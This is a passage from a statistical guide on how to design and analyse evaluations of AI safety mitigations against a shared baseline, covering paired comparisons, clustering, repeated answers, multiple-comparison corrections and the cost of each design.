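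A shared baseline exaggerates the winner's effect less than separate baselines do. If the shared baseline happens to score badly, all nine mitigations look better by the same amount, so the error doesn't affect which one wins. With separate baselines, a mitigation can also win because its own baseline scored badly. The noise that affects the choice of winner then rises from 2.5 points to 3.5, and the winner looks more than 5 points too good. The shared baseline's error remains in the effect the team reports, but it is as likely to lower that effect as to raise it.

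Corrections for multiple comparisons make it harder for a useless mitigation to pass, but they don't change the estimated effect of the best-scoring mitigation, so it stays exaggerated. Dunnett's joint confidence intervals remain valid for that mitigation, but they are wide.

The direct remedy is to test both the winner and the baseline again, since reusing the old baseline figure would carry its error into the second result. A confirmation run with 400 new answers from each takes 800 answers, a fifth of the 4,000 that the first round took with equal arms. The run makes only one comparison, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

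If the team spends the rest of its 7,200 answers on confirmation, it can collect 1,600 from each of the two arms, which gives an 81% chance of confirming a true 5-point drop. Suppose only one of the nine mitigations works, and it cuts compliance by 5 points. The team will pick it in the first round about 69% of the time, and will both pick and confirm it about 56% of the time. A single round with the √K ratio and Bonferroni's correction would detect it only 26% of the time. The two-round plan drops the other eight mitigations after the first round, which is a loss if several work and the team wants to use them all.

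The confirmation run needs new requests as well as new answers. A prompt may have scored best because it suits the particular 400 requests in the first round, and it would keep that advantage if it were tested on them again. Writing and checking new requests may well cost more than the 800 answers.

### Correction methods on small AI tests

Most of the theory on corrections comes from medicine and agriculture, where outcomes differ from the pass-or-fail scores of a short AI test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares the methods on simulated AI evaluations and samples from real benchmarks. Arawjo made the comparison while building evalstats, a free Python package that chooses a method automatically.

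A small test can pick the wrong winner. In one demonstration, Arawjo ran eight prompts for sorting support tickets on a small model and treated the results on 120 tickets as the truth. In repeated draws of 20 tickets, the top-scoring prompt was not the best one 43% of the time. With a correction for all 28 pairs of prompts, evalstats ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3% of draws of 20 tickets, compared with 97% of draws of 80.

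The main simulations covered three to 20 arms and 15 to 1,000 items, and compared eleven strategies, including no correction. They tested every pair of arms, not each arm against a baseline, and did not include Dunnett's method. On pass-or-fail scores, Bonferroni's correction was much stricter than intended, with a family-wise error rate of 0.2% for 15 items and 2.6% for 100, against a target of 5%. This was partly because the underlying test is already too strict with so few items. In a single comparison on 20 items, it gave a false positive about 1% of the time instead of 5%.

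Arawjo recommends two less familiar methods, Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer's procedure for fewer. Romano–Wolf works through the comparisons in order, as Holm's method does, but resamples the data to estimate how strongly they are correlated. Dunnett's method derives that correlation from the sizes of the arms, so it does not account for correlation that arises because the arms answer the same items. Shaffer's procedure refines Holm's for comparing all pairs. If A differs from B, then C cannot equal both, so fewer false positives remain possible and the significance thresholds can be looser. Comparisons with a single baseline do not constrain one another in this way, so for them Shaffer's procedure is the same as Holm's.

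The differences in power were small. On pass-or-fail scores, the chance of showing that the best arm differed from every other was 21.0% with Bonferroni, 21.9% with Holm and 22.8% with each of the two recommended methods. A team that already uses Holm would gain little power by switching to either of them, and far more by adding items.

Romano–Wolf can also produce too many false positives when one outcome is very rare, and Arawjo advises against it if any arm has fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome. A mitigation that cuts compliance to 1% would leave about four harmful answers in 400, so a team with a mitigation this effective should use Holm's correction for all nine comparisons.

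## The case for relying on shared test items

All ten arms in the example answer the same 400 requests. The mitigated models are closely related to the baseline, so they tend to comply with the same requests and refuse the same ones. Statisticians who study AI evaluations therefore advise teams to give every arm identical items, compare the arms item by item, and collect several answers to each item.

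### How item difficulty cancels

Let dᵢ be the baseline's average score on item i over endless repeated answers. For a harmful request, this is the rate at which the baseline complies, and it serves as the item's difficulty. Let eᵢ be the mitigation's effect on that item. Each single answer also has some answer noise, so

baseline score = dᵢ + answer noise,

mitigation score = dᵢ + eᵢ + answer noise.

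Subtracting the baseline score from the mitigation score removes dᵢ and leaves the effect plus the noise of two answers. Take six invented requests, with compliance rates from so many answers that the answer noise has averaged out:

| Request | Baseline complies | Mitigated model complies | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | −10 |
| B | 90% | 70% | −20 |
| C | 70% | 60% | −10 |
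| D | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| E | 10% | 0% | −10 |
| F | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Average | 50% | 40% | −10 |

The rates in each of the two middle columns span 90 points or more, so treating the columns as separate samples gives a standard error of 23 points for the 10-point drop. The differences span only 20 points, and using them instead gives a standard error of 2.6 points.

With one answer per item, the scores again include answer noise. Suppose the team's 400 requests are like these six. In an unpaired comparison, the variances of the two arms' scores add up to 0.49, with 0.27 from item difficulty and 0.22 from answer noise. Pairing replaces the 0.27 with the variance of the effect across items, which is only 0.003 here. The standard error falls from 3.5 points to 2.3, and the smallest significant drop falls from 6.9 points to 4.6. Pairing reaches 4.6 points with 4,000 answers, one per request from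 each arm, whereas independent draws required all 7,200 answers and the √K ratio.

### Miller's formula for paired comparisons

The standard reference is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper that Anthropic's post summarises. If Dᵢ is the difference between two arms on item i, and D̄ is its average over n items, the paired standard error is

√( Σ(Dᵢ − D̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the arms' scores correlate across items. When both arms have the same variance, pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation. Anthropic found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular evaluations. In that range, pairing reduces the variance as much as using 1.4 to 3.3 times as many items would without pairing. The correlation across the six requests above is 0.55. Pairing only requires the team to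 keep each item's score as well as the average.

On pass-or-fail items, a paired test uses only the items on which the two models differ. In the example, a typical result would be 66 requests on which only the baseline complied, 26 on which only the mitigated model did, and 308 on which both did the same. McNemar's test divides the difference between the first two counts by the square root of their sum, which gives 40/√92, or 4.2 standard errors, compared with 2.9 in the unpaired calculation. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026) uses this test to evaluate a safety prompt on medical questions, pairing each model's answers with and without the prompt.

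### Repeated answers

Pairing doesn't remove answer noise. To reduce it, Miller recommends having the model answer each item K times and using the average as the item's score, which divides the answer noise by K. With ten answers per item from each arm, the paired standard error in the example would fall from 2.3 points to 0.8. Without pairing, ten answers would only lower it from 3.5 to 2.7, because the variation in item difficulty would remain.

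Miller also gives a formula for the number of items a paired comparison needs. At the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, it is

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_B²/K_B + σ_T²/K_T) / δ²,

where ω² is the effect variation across items, σ_B² and σ_T² are the answer noise of the baseline and the mitigation, K_B and K_T are their answers per item, and δ is the effect the team wants to detect. With the variances in the example, detecting a 5-point drop takes about 690 items with one answer each, or 147 items with five answers each. The second plan uses slightly more answers, 735 per arm, but the team has to write only about a fifth as many requests. For a fixed number of answers, new items are always at least as good as repeated answers to old ones. They are only slightly better when the effect is nearly the same on every item, and much better when it varies a lot.

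One of Miller's worked examples uses the correct formula but the wrong value of ω². Miller assumes no answer noise, scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a correlation of 0.5, and concludes that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. That figure uses an ω² of 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, for which 727 questions are enough.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into each answer, as a way to remove answer noise with less sampling. Suppose a model's chance of complying is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so each item scores either 0 or 1. The answer noise disappears, but the variance between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated answers can't reduce that part. The average score can also change. If the chances are spread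 evenly between one third and 1, it rises from 67% to 75%. In a comparison of two arms, temperature zero would hide a small change in the compliance rate on most items and turn it into a complete reversal on a few.

When the answer is a single token, the evaluator can avoid answer noise by scoring that token's probability. This works for multiple-choice questions but rarely for harmful requests, where a grader has to read the whole reply.

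### Wang's measurements

Miller explained why repeated answers help but didn't measure how much they help in practice. Wang measured this using millions of item-level results. For every pair of models on a benchmark, Wang subtracted one model's score from the other's on each item, then split the variance of that difference into the answer noise and the variation of the average difference from item to item. When one model is a baseline and the other a mitigation, the second part is the effect variation across items. The study covers more than 100,000 pairs and concentrates on models with similar scores, because telling a very good model from a very bad one doesn't require a sensitive test.

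When an evaluator splits the variance using only a few answers per item, each item's average still contains some answer noise, which looks like variation between items. In a check on 500 mathematics problems with five answers each, the uncorrected estimate of the variation between items was off by about 70%. Wang subtracts this noise, and a team that estimates the split from a small pilot should do the same.

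The main finding is that answer noise usually exceeds the variation between items in paired comparisons. On the mathematics problems, the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from answers. The gap was much wider for 150 checkpoints (versions of models saved during training) on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. According to Wang's online results, the choice of tasks contributed 1.8 points to the standard error of a single model's score but only 0.22 points to that of a paired difference. The total paired standard error was 1.9 points, nearly all of it from answer noise, which repeated answers could reduce.

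Wang illustrates the consequences with two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, the 164-question programming test from the earlier example:

| Type of comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per item | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

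Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold by about a quarter. Using both lowers it to between a fifth and a third of its original value, because each removes noise that the other does not.

The gain should be greatest in controlled experiments on similar models, and tests of mitigations are experiments of this kind. In one of Wang's examples, an unpaired analysis on SWE-bench Verified could not distinguish two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. A paired analysis with one answer per task put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging the scores over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

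Wang also offers a rule of thumb for teams with one answer per item. On most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. For the team's 400 requests that is 2.5 points, close to the 2.3 in the example. The rule follows if item difficulty has a particular U-shaped distribution, with most items either very easy or very hard for both models. This distribution fits Wang's data well. The rule fails on multiple-choice tests where the models do little better than guessing, because their correct answers are then only weakly correlated.

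Which kind of noise is larger also depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer noise was larger at temperature 0.8, and variation between items was larger at 0.2. The total was about the same at both, which is consistent with Miller's argument about temperature.

With enough repeated answers, even a tiny difference becomes significant, as in Wang's example of two models with true accuracies of 60% and 61% on every question. A team should therefore decide in advance how large a drop in compliance would justify using a mitigation. Averages can also hide a difference that matters for safety. A model that complies 10% of the time with every request has the same average as one that always complies with 10% of the requests and never with the rest. An attacker who tries each request ten times will succeed with about 65% of the requests against the first model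 but only 10% against the second.

### Whether refusals are as noisy as correct answers

All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and refusals may behave differently. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A separate model judged whether each reply was a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, the verdict changed with the seed for between 13% and 24% of the requests, depending on the model. The other requests got the same verdict with all five seeds, so repeating them would have added little.

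The unstable requests were concentrated in certain topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright requests had unstable verdicts over the full set of seeds and temperatures, but none of the self-harm requests did. The judge also caused some of the instability, since between 5% and 12% of verdicts changed even at temperature zero, where the answers should hardly vary.

Larsen didn't compare any model with a mitigated version, so these results don't show how much a mitigation's effect varies between requests. The variation could be large if refusals are nearly deterministic. Suppose a mitigation makes the model always refuse 40 of the 400 requests that it used to comply with every time, and changes nothing else. Compliance falls by 10 points, as in the earlier example, but the effect is now 100 points on a tenth of the requests and zero on the rest. With no answer noise, the paired standard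 error is 1.5 points however many answers the team collects per request. The unpaired standard error would be 3.5 points, so pairing still helps a great deal, but only adding new requests would improve the result further.

A team can collect a few repeated answers from the baseline and one or two mitigations to find out which of these cases it is closer to. The result also affects how many answers the baseline needs. Repeated answers are also limited because a seed or server fault that shifts a whole run affects all of them.

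### Related items

The paired formula still assumes that items are independent, so Miller adapts it for clusters of related items. The team sums the deviations Dᵢ − D̄ within each cluster, squares each sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. If a mitigation does unusually well on every item in a cluster, the deviations accumulate before squaring and the standard error grows. Unrelated deviations within clusters partly cancel, which leaves the standard error close to the ordinary paired one.

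The more than threefold inflation that Anthropic reported comes from Miller's measurement on DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage. The clustered standard error there was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. These figures are for single-model scores. Clustering should usually matter less for the difference between two models' scores, because pairing removes whatever makes a passage hard for both.

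Later work has confirmed this in most cases, with some large exceptions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports how clustering by subject affects paired differences between adjacently ranked models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects. For the median pair, clustering multiplied the variance by 1.88, making the standard error 1.4 times as large. For two of the nine pairs, it multiplied the variance by 6.7 and 31.5, because the gap between the models came mainly from a few subjects. These individual estimates are rough because there are only 14 clusters. Still, a mitigation could easily produce the same pattern. For example, a filter might block every request about weapons and have no effect on fraud.

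Items from one template are much more alike than questions in one subject. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has thousands of questions generated from far fewer rules. They carry about as much information as 130 independent questions, so the margin of error on a score is 7.5 points rather than 1.2. In a paired test of the top two models, treating the questions as independent made the p-value about three times too small.

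In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) varied the number of templates in GSM-Symbolic, a test that makes many versions of a school mathematics problem by changing its details. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw of problems to the next. When they came from ten templates with ten versions each, it was 9.2 points. If versions of the same template are as alike as these, going from five to ten versions per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. In the earlier case of 40 scenarios with ten wordings each, one arm's score would have a standard error of 6.9 points if the wordings were as alike as Qiu's versions, not far below the 7.9 points for wordings that the model always treats alike.

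The usual corrections also need a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu tried resampling whole clusters, a method closely related to clustered standard errors. With ten templates, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With tasks from only two SWE-bench repositories, the figure was 53%. Qiu instead estimates the similarity within clusters from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval accordingly. For average scores, the widened intervals contained the true value between 93% and 98% of the time. An AI team often has such earlier results already, from testing previous mitigations. Qiu's corrections are for single scores, so to use them for comparisons, the team would have to measure how similar the score differences are within clusters.

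### One model for all the arms

Miller's formulas compare two arms at a time. Mandujano Reyes extends them to any number of arms with one statistical model, in which each score is the sum of an overall average, an arm effect, an item effect and leftover noise. All the arms share the same item effects, so the analysis removes item difficulty from every comparison at once. With two arms, the model gives the same result as Miller's paired test. For clustered items, it adds an effect for each cluster.

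Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on the same 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and found accuracies between 23.8% and 29.1%. A single test of whether any of the models differed used the F statistic, the ratio of the variation between models to the leftover noise. F was 2.90 (p = 0.013) when the analysis ignored the shared questions and 4.45 (p = 0.0005) when it took them into account.

The comparisons between individual models seem to provide weaker support for pairing. Five of the 15 were significant at the 5% level with pairing, and five were without it. Three of the five paired results remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

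Pairing did make these comparisons more precise, reducing a typical standard error from about 1.6 points to 1.3. The count stayed at five because none of the other ten pairs happened to cross the threshold, although one came close, with a p-value of 0.051. The benefit is clearer under the correction's stricter threshold. Three of the 15 comparisons survived the correction with pairing, but only one would have survived without it, going by the standard errors that Mandujano Reyes reports for single models.

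The reduction was modest because these models' answers were moderately correlated. The published standard errors imply correlations between 0.26 and 0.50, with the highest between Yi-6B and its chat version. A prompt or a light fine-tune probably changes a model less than chat training does, so mitigated models' answers may correlate more strongly with their baseline's than most of these models' answers did with one another.

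The joint analysis has to match the arms on individual items. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a version with effects for the 14 subjects but none for the questions, and the standard error was hardly smaller than without pairing. The joint analysis also assumes the same amount of leftover noise in every comparison. This was a fair approximation for six similar models, whose separate paired standard errors ranged from 1.1 to 1.4 points. If some of nine mitigations barely change the model and others reverse its behaviour on many requests, the assumption would be less suitable, and a separate paired test for each mitigation is safer.

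### Error bars on small tests

All of these methods normally rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many evaluations are too small for this approximation. Tests of advanced or specialised abilities often have only tens or hundreds of items, and larger benchmarks often consist of small categories.

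In simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items with known true scores, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time at 100 items and less often on smaller tests. The intervals were also too narrow for comparisons of two models, whether paired or unpaired, and clustered standard errors did not solve the problem for related items. Resampling the items (the bootstrap) was no more reliable on small tests.

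The failure is most obvious when a mitigation works very well. If the model refuses all 20 requests in a category, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the team were certain the model would never comply. For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which uses a different formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all compliance rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With either interval, the upper limit on the compliance rate is about 16% after 20 refusals out of 20 and about 0.9% after 400 out of 400.

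For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian model that estimates both arms' rates and the correlation between them. They also accept a simpler version that ignores the pairing, though its intervals are wider. For clustered items, they use a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate, the only method they tried that had the right coverage at every sample size.

Most of the simulations drew the true scores from the same distribution that the Bayesian methods assume, which favours those methods somewhat. Bowyer and colleagues also tested cases where the assumption was wrong, and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. For the team's overall comparison, with 400 independent requests and compliance near 50%, the choice of method makes little difference. It matters more when the team reports results for each type of harm separately,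 or when a mitigation leaves only a few harmful answers.

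## How much of the saving survives when items and answers are dependent

For nine mitigations, a shared baseline at the √K ratio cuts the cost by 56% if every answer is an independent draw. But in an AI evaluation, the baseline and the mitigated models all answer the same items, and pairing their answers by item already removes much of the noise that a larger control group would average out. Adding the price of the answers to Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives the saving that remains.

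### One baseline answer per item

Suppose each mitigation answers each of n unrelated items mₜ times, and the baseline answers each item m₀ times. As before, ω² is the effect variation across items. The answer noise is σₜ² for a mitigation and σ₀² for the baseline. One comparison then has variance

V = (ω² + σₜ²/mₜ + σ₀²/m₀)/n.

If a mitigated answer costs cₜ and a baseline answer costs c₀, K comparisons cost

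nK(mₜcₜ + m₀c₀) with own controls,

n(Kmₜcₜ + m₀c₀) with a shared control.

Sharing the baseline lowers the cost without changing V, because each comparison uses the same number of answers to the same items in both designs. With one answer per item from every arm and equal prices, the team with nine mitigations therefore keeps the basic 44% saving and loses no precision. Noisy answers, variation in the effect and dependence between items don't change this, because they affect both designs equally.

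This basic saving made up four fifths of the total saving in the independent case. Dependence can reduce only the other fifth, which came from making the control larger than the other arms.

### How many baseline answers are worth buying

Assume for now that new items cost nothing, perhaps because the team has a large bank of them. Each mitigated model should then answer each item once, because an answer to a new item is at least as good as a repeated answer to an old one.

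This rule applies to plain averages. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) covers a measure of how AI judges respond to changes in their prompts. Part of the noise in that measure falls with the square of the number of repeats, so some repetition is worthwhile even when items are free.

With mₜ = 1, the best m₀ is the one that minimises V times the cost. This product does not depend on n, because doubling the items halves V and doubles the cost. Without n, it is

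(ω² + σₜ² + σ₀²/m₀)(Kcₜ + m₀c₀).

Two terms of the expanded product contain m₀. One is m₀c₀(ω² + σₜ²), which grows with m₀, and the other is Kcₜσ₀²/m₀, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

m₀ = √( Kcₜσ₀² / (c₀(ω² + σₜ²)) ).

With equal prices, equal answer noise and no effect variation, the best number of baseline answers per item is √K. This number falls as the effect variation ω² grows, because extra baseline answers reduce only the baseline's own noise, not the effect variation. Each item should still have at least one baseline answer. Without one, the team cannot take a difference on that item, and item difficulty affects the comparison again.

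The next table gives the cost of a shared control relative to that of a separate control for each mitigation, at equal precision. Answers from both kinds of arm have the same price and a noise of 1, so ω² = 3 means that the effect variation is three times one arm's answer noise. The number in brackets is the best whole number of baseline answers per item.

| Mitigations | ω² = 0 | ω² = 1 | ω² = 3 | One baseline answer per item, any ω² |
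|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 (2) | 0.63 (1) | 0.63 (1) | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.44 (3) | 0.51 (2) | 0.55 (2) | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.39 (4) | 0.46 (3) | 0.51 (2) | 0.53 |

For nine mitigations, enlarging the control saves a further 11% of the own-control cost when the effect is the same on every item, 5% when ω² = 1, and less than 1% when ω² = 3.

The best number of baseline answers per item depends on quantities that the team doesn't know in advance. Wani and Singh (2026), in *Power-optimal allocation in multi-arm cluster randomized trials*, face the same problem in trials that randomise whole villages or schools. They find that a design tuned to one guess about the treatment effects can put nearly all the villages into a few arms, and can do badly if the guess is wrong, so they also derive designs that maximise worst-case power. An AI team with nine mitigations at equal prices can compromise by collecting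 two baseline answers per item, which costs at most about 3% more than the best design for any ω² between 0 and 5.

Two large trials in Bangladesh and Kenya, known together as WASH Benefits, used a design very close to this one to test water, sanitation, handwashing and nutrition programmes on small groups of households. *Geographic pair matching in large-scale cluster randomized trials* (Arnold, Rerolle and colleagues, 2024) describes how the investigators formed blocks of neighbouring groups. Within each block, they assigned one group to each of six programmes and two groups to the control. A block is like a test item that each model with a mitigation answers once and the baseline model answers twice. Giving each programme its own control group would have required 12 groups per block instead of eight.

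*Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea* explains that the Kenyan trial included a second control group to increase power, because it compared six programmes with the control. By the formula above, two or three control groups per block would be equally good for six programmes if the effects did not vary from block to block.

Matching neighbours also reduced the variance. Arnold and colleagues compared 14 health outcomes between the control groups and the groups that received nutrition programmes. Ignoring the matching would have multiplied the variance by 1.1 to 3.3, depending on the outcome. This factor was close to 1/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between matched groups. The same relation holds for paired test items.

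### Where real evaluations fall

In Wang's measurements, ω² is near the low end of the table. On the 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from items was typically less than half that from both models' answers, so ω² was below about 0.5 in the table's units. With nine mitigations, sharing one control would then cost at most 0.49 times as much as giving each mitigation its own. In the two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from items was about one sixth of that from answers, which makes ω² about 0.06 and the relative cost 0.45.

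ω² is higher when answers are less random. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times each, at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. For the median model, the variation in difficulty between problems was about three times the answer noise.

Those figures are for single models. In a comparison, ω² also depends on how strongly the two models' pass rates correlate across problems. Two such models would have an ω² of about 3 if the correlation were 0.5, but 0.6 if it were 0.9. A light mitigation probably resembles the second case, unless it changes the model's behaviour completely on a few items and not at all on the rest.

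The table below shows what this means for the example team's 7,200 answers. The first column of standard errors assumes requests like the six in the previous section. The second assumes that section's all-or-nothing case, in which a mitigation blocks a tenth of the requests and there is no answer noise.

| Design | Requests | Standard error, similar effects (points) | Standard error, all-or-nothing effect (points) |
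|---|---|---|---|
| Own baselines, one answer each | 400 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Shared baseline, one answer | 720 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Shared baseline, three answers | 600 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Sharing the baseline brings most of the improvement in both cases. Tripling the baseline answers helps slightly in the first case but hurts slightly in the second, because there the team gives up 120 new requests to collect answers that add no information.

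### When the team cannot add items

Many teams have a fixed set of items and can only repeat answers. As they add answers, V falls towards a lower limit of ω²/n. With 400 requests, the standard error at that limit is 0.3 points for the mitigation with similar effects and 1.5 points for the all-or-nothing one, so repeated answers help only with the first.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found such a limit with 200 questions from the MMLU test. One strategy used each call on a new question, and its error stopped falling once it ran out of questions. Using the remaining calls on different wordings of the prompt roughly halved the error.

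Above the floor, the √K rule applies again, with the same adjustments for price and noise as before, because the team can reduce only σₜ²/mₜ + σ₀²/m₀. Suppose prices and answer noise are equal, and the team wants the precision that three answers per item from every arm would give. Giving each mitigation its own baseline would take 54 answers per item, or 21,600 for the 400 requests. Taking two answers per item from each mitigation and six from a shared baseline gives the same V with 9,600 answers. This saves the full 56%, whatever the value of ω². If one answer per item from each arm is already precise enough, the team has no repeats to cut from the mitigations, and the saving is the basic 44%.

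A team may also care only about the items it has. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. In that case, variation in the effect across items is part of the result rather than a source of error, so the team can leave ω² out of V.

The choice between these two aims greatly affects the error bars. Zhou and colleagues considered an evaluator who treats five runs on each of 99 problems as 495 independent results. For a typical model, the resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for conclusions about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for conclusions about those 99.

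A few repeated runs can show whether more would be useful. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs, and use the disagreement between repeats to narrow the confidence interval when answers hardly vary. On a programming benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the intervals were narrower on average than with random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. They studied the scores of individual models, but a safety team could use the same idea for requests that its baseline almost always refuses.

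### Items that cost money

If each item costs q to write and check, the total with a shared control is n(q + Kmₜcₜ + m₀c₀). Minimising V times this cost gives

mₜ = √( qσₜ² / (Kcₜω²) ) and m₀ = √( qσ₀² / (c₀ω²) ),

provided that neither is below one. Expensive items justify more answers to each, and the ratio between the arms is √K again.

Sharing the control can save a smaller fraction of the total cost when items are more expensive, because the team has to pay for the items in either design. The next table covers nine mitigations with equal prices and ω² = 1, and assumes each design uses its best number of answers per item.

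| Price of an item, in answers | Saving from a shared control |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 100 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 10% |

At a price of 100 answers, the best shared design has about three answers from each mitigation and ten from the baseline.

Zhou and colleagues derived the corresponding rule for one model. On their benchmark, a second run becomes worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. The threshold is usually higher with several mitigations, because repeating every arm costs more. With nine mitigations and ω² = 1, a team should repeat the mitigated answers only if an item costs more than nine times as much as an answer. Small errors in the assumed cost matter little. Zhou and colleagues calculate that with five runs, the interval would be only 1.3% wider than the best possible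 if problems cost ten times as much as assumed, and 9% wider if they cost a tenth as much.

They think a more important reason to run each problem more than once is that an evaluator cannot separate answer noise from differences between problems with a single run. Two or three runs per problem were enough to estimate both. A team with nine mitigations could start by collecting two answers per item from every arm on part of its item set, then use the estimates to plan the rest of the evaluation.

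### Related items

If the items come in clusters of s, and ρ is the correlation between a mitigation's effects on two items in the same cluster, the variance becomes

V = ( ω²(1 + (s − 1)ρ) + σₜ²/mₜ + σ₀²/m₀ )/n.

Clustering increases only the effect variation, because fresh answers to related items still have independent noise. It therefore affects the design as a larger ω² would. The basic saving stays at 44%, and a larger control becomes less useful.

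If 400 requests consist of 40 scenarios in ten wordings each, with ρ = 0.5, variation in the effect counts 5.5 times. An ω² of 1 effectively becomes 5.5, and one baseline answer per item is about as good as any other number of answers. The standard error of each comparison is also nearly 60% larger than for unrelated items. If the mitigation had almost the same effect on every request, as in the table of six, clustering would raise the standard error only from 2.3 points to 2.4.

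Published comparisons suggest that the difference can be large. For the median pair of adjacent models on MMLU-Pro, clustering increases the variance 1.88-fold, which would be equivalent to raising ω² from 1 to about 3.6.

Clusters also change how best to use extra answers. With a fixed number of scenarios, a new wording is always at least as good as a second answer to an old wording, because it averages out some effect variation as well as answer noise. But adding wordings cannot bring V below ρω² divided by the number of scenarios, so the team eventually needs new scenarios to reduce V further.

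The correlation may differ from one mitigation to the next. A filter that blocks every request about weapons produces very uniform results within that topic, while a general safety instruction may not. Wani and Singh allow for such differences and note that a village contributes less information when its inhabitants' outcomes are more alike. They test whether any of the arms differ, so their allocations do not apply directly to comparisons with a baseline.

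Miller gives clustered versions of ω² and both answer-noise terms, which a team can estimate from earlier results. For a pilot, Miller advises sampling whole clusters, because scattered single items would not show how similar the items in a cluster are.

### Shared items also link the comparisons

Own controls would not make the nine comparisons independent if all of them used the same items. Let τ be the correlation, from item to item, between the effects of two mitigations, and suppose that both have the same ω² and the same answer noise. With a shared baseline, the errors of the two comparisons have a correlation of

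(τω² + σ₀²/m₀) / (ω² + σₜ²/mₜ + σ₀²/m₀).

With own baselines, the term σ₀²/m₀ disappears from the top line but τω² stays. For one answer per item and τ = 0.8, the correlations are:

| Effect variation (ω²) | Own baselines, same items | Shared baseline, same items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

A positive τ is likely. No mitigation can reduce compliance with a request that the baseline already refuses, so none of the nine helps on those items. Similar mitigations probably also succeed on similar requests. If the 400 requests happen to include too many that are easy to block, every mitigation looks better than it is, even if each has its own baseline.

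Separate baselines therefore protect the team less than the calculations for clinical trials suggest. The comparisons would be fully independent only if each used different items, which would take 3,600 requests instead of 400.

These correlated errors are easiest to misread when a team breaks its results down by topic. Kudenchuk and Hallstrom (2008), in *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control*, examined a heart-failure trial that compared both a defibrillator and the drug amiodarone with a single placebo group. Overall, the defibrillator reduced deaths by 23% and the drug had no significant effect. But among patients with more severe symptoms, the defibrillator seemed not to help, contrary to other trials, and the drug seemed to do harm.

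Across seven subgroups, the two treatments' results had a correlation of 0.92. A shared control of that size should produce a correlation of about 0.55, and Kudenchuk and Hallstrom put the probability of one as high as 0.92 at 5%. They concluded that the placebo patients with severe symptoms had probably done unusually well by chance. When they compared the two treatments directly, without the placebo group, the difference between mild and severe cases was no longer significant. Their explanation is plausible but not certain, because they had access only to published summaries.

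If all nine mitigations look weak on fraud requests, an AI team can rerun the baseline on those requests alone to check whether chance error in its answers is the cause. That error will shrink as new answers come in. If the weakness remains, it probably comes from the requests or the mitigations, and the team needs new fraud requests to tell which.

### When one kind of answer costs more

With one answer per item from every arm, sharing saves this fraction of the answering cost:

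(K − 1)c₀ / ( K(cₜ + c₀) ).

With nine mitigations, sharing the baseline cuts the evaluation cost by 44% if a mitigated answer costs the same as a baseline answer, 30% if it costs twice as much, 15% if it costs five times as much, and 4% if it costs 20 times as much.

Such differences in price can arise when a mitigation adds a second model or makes an agent take more steps. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article published on Hugging Face, reports a 33-fold spread in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks. Not all of these configurations were safety measures, but the spread suggests how much the software around a model can change the price.

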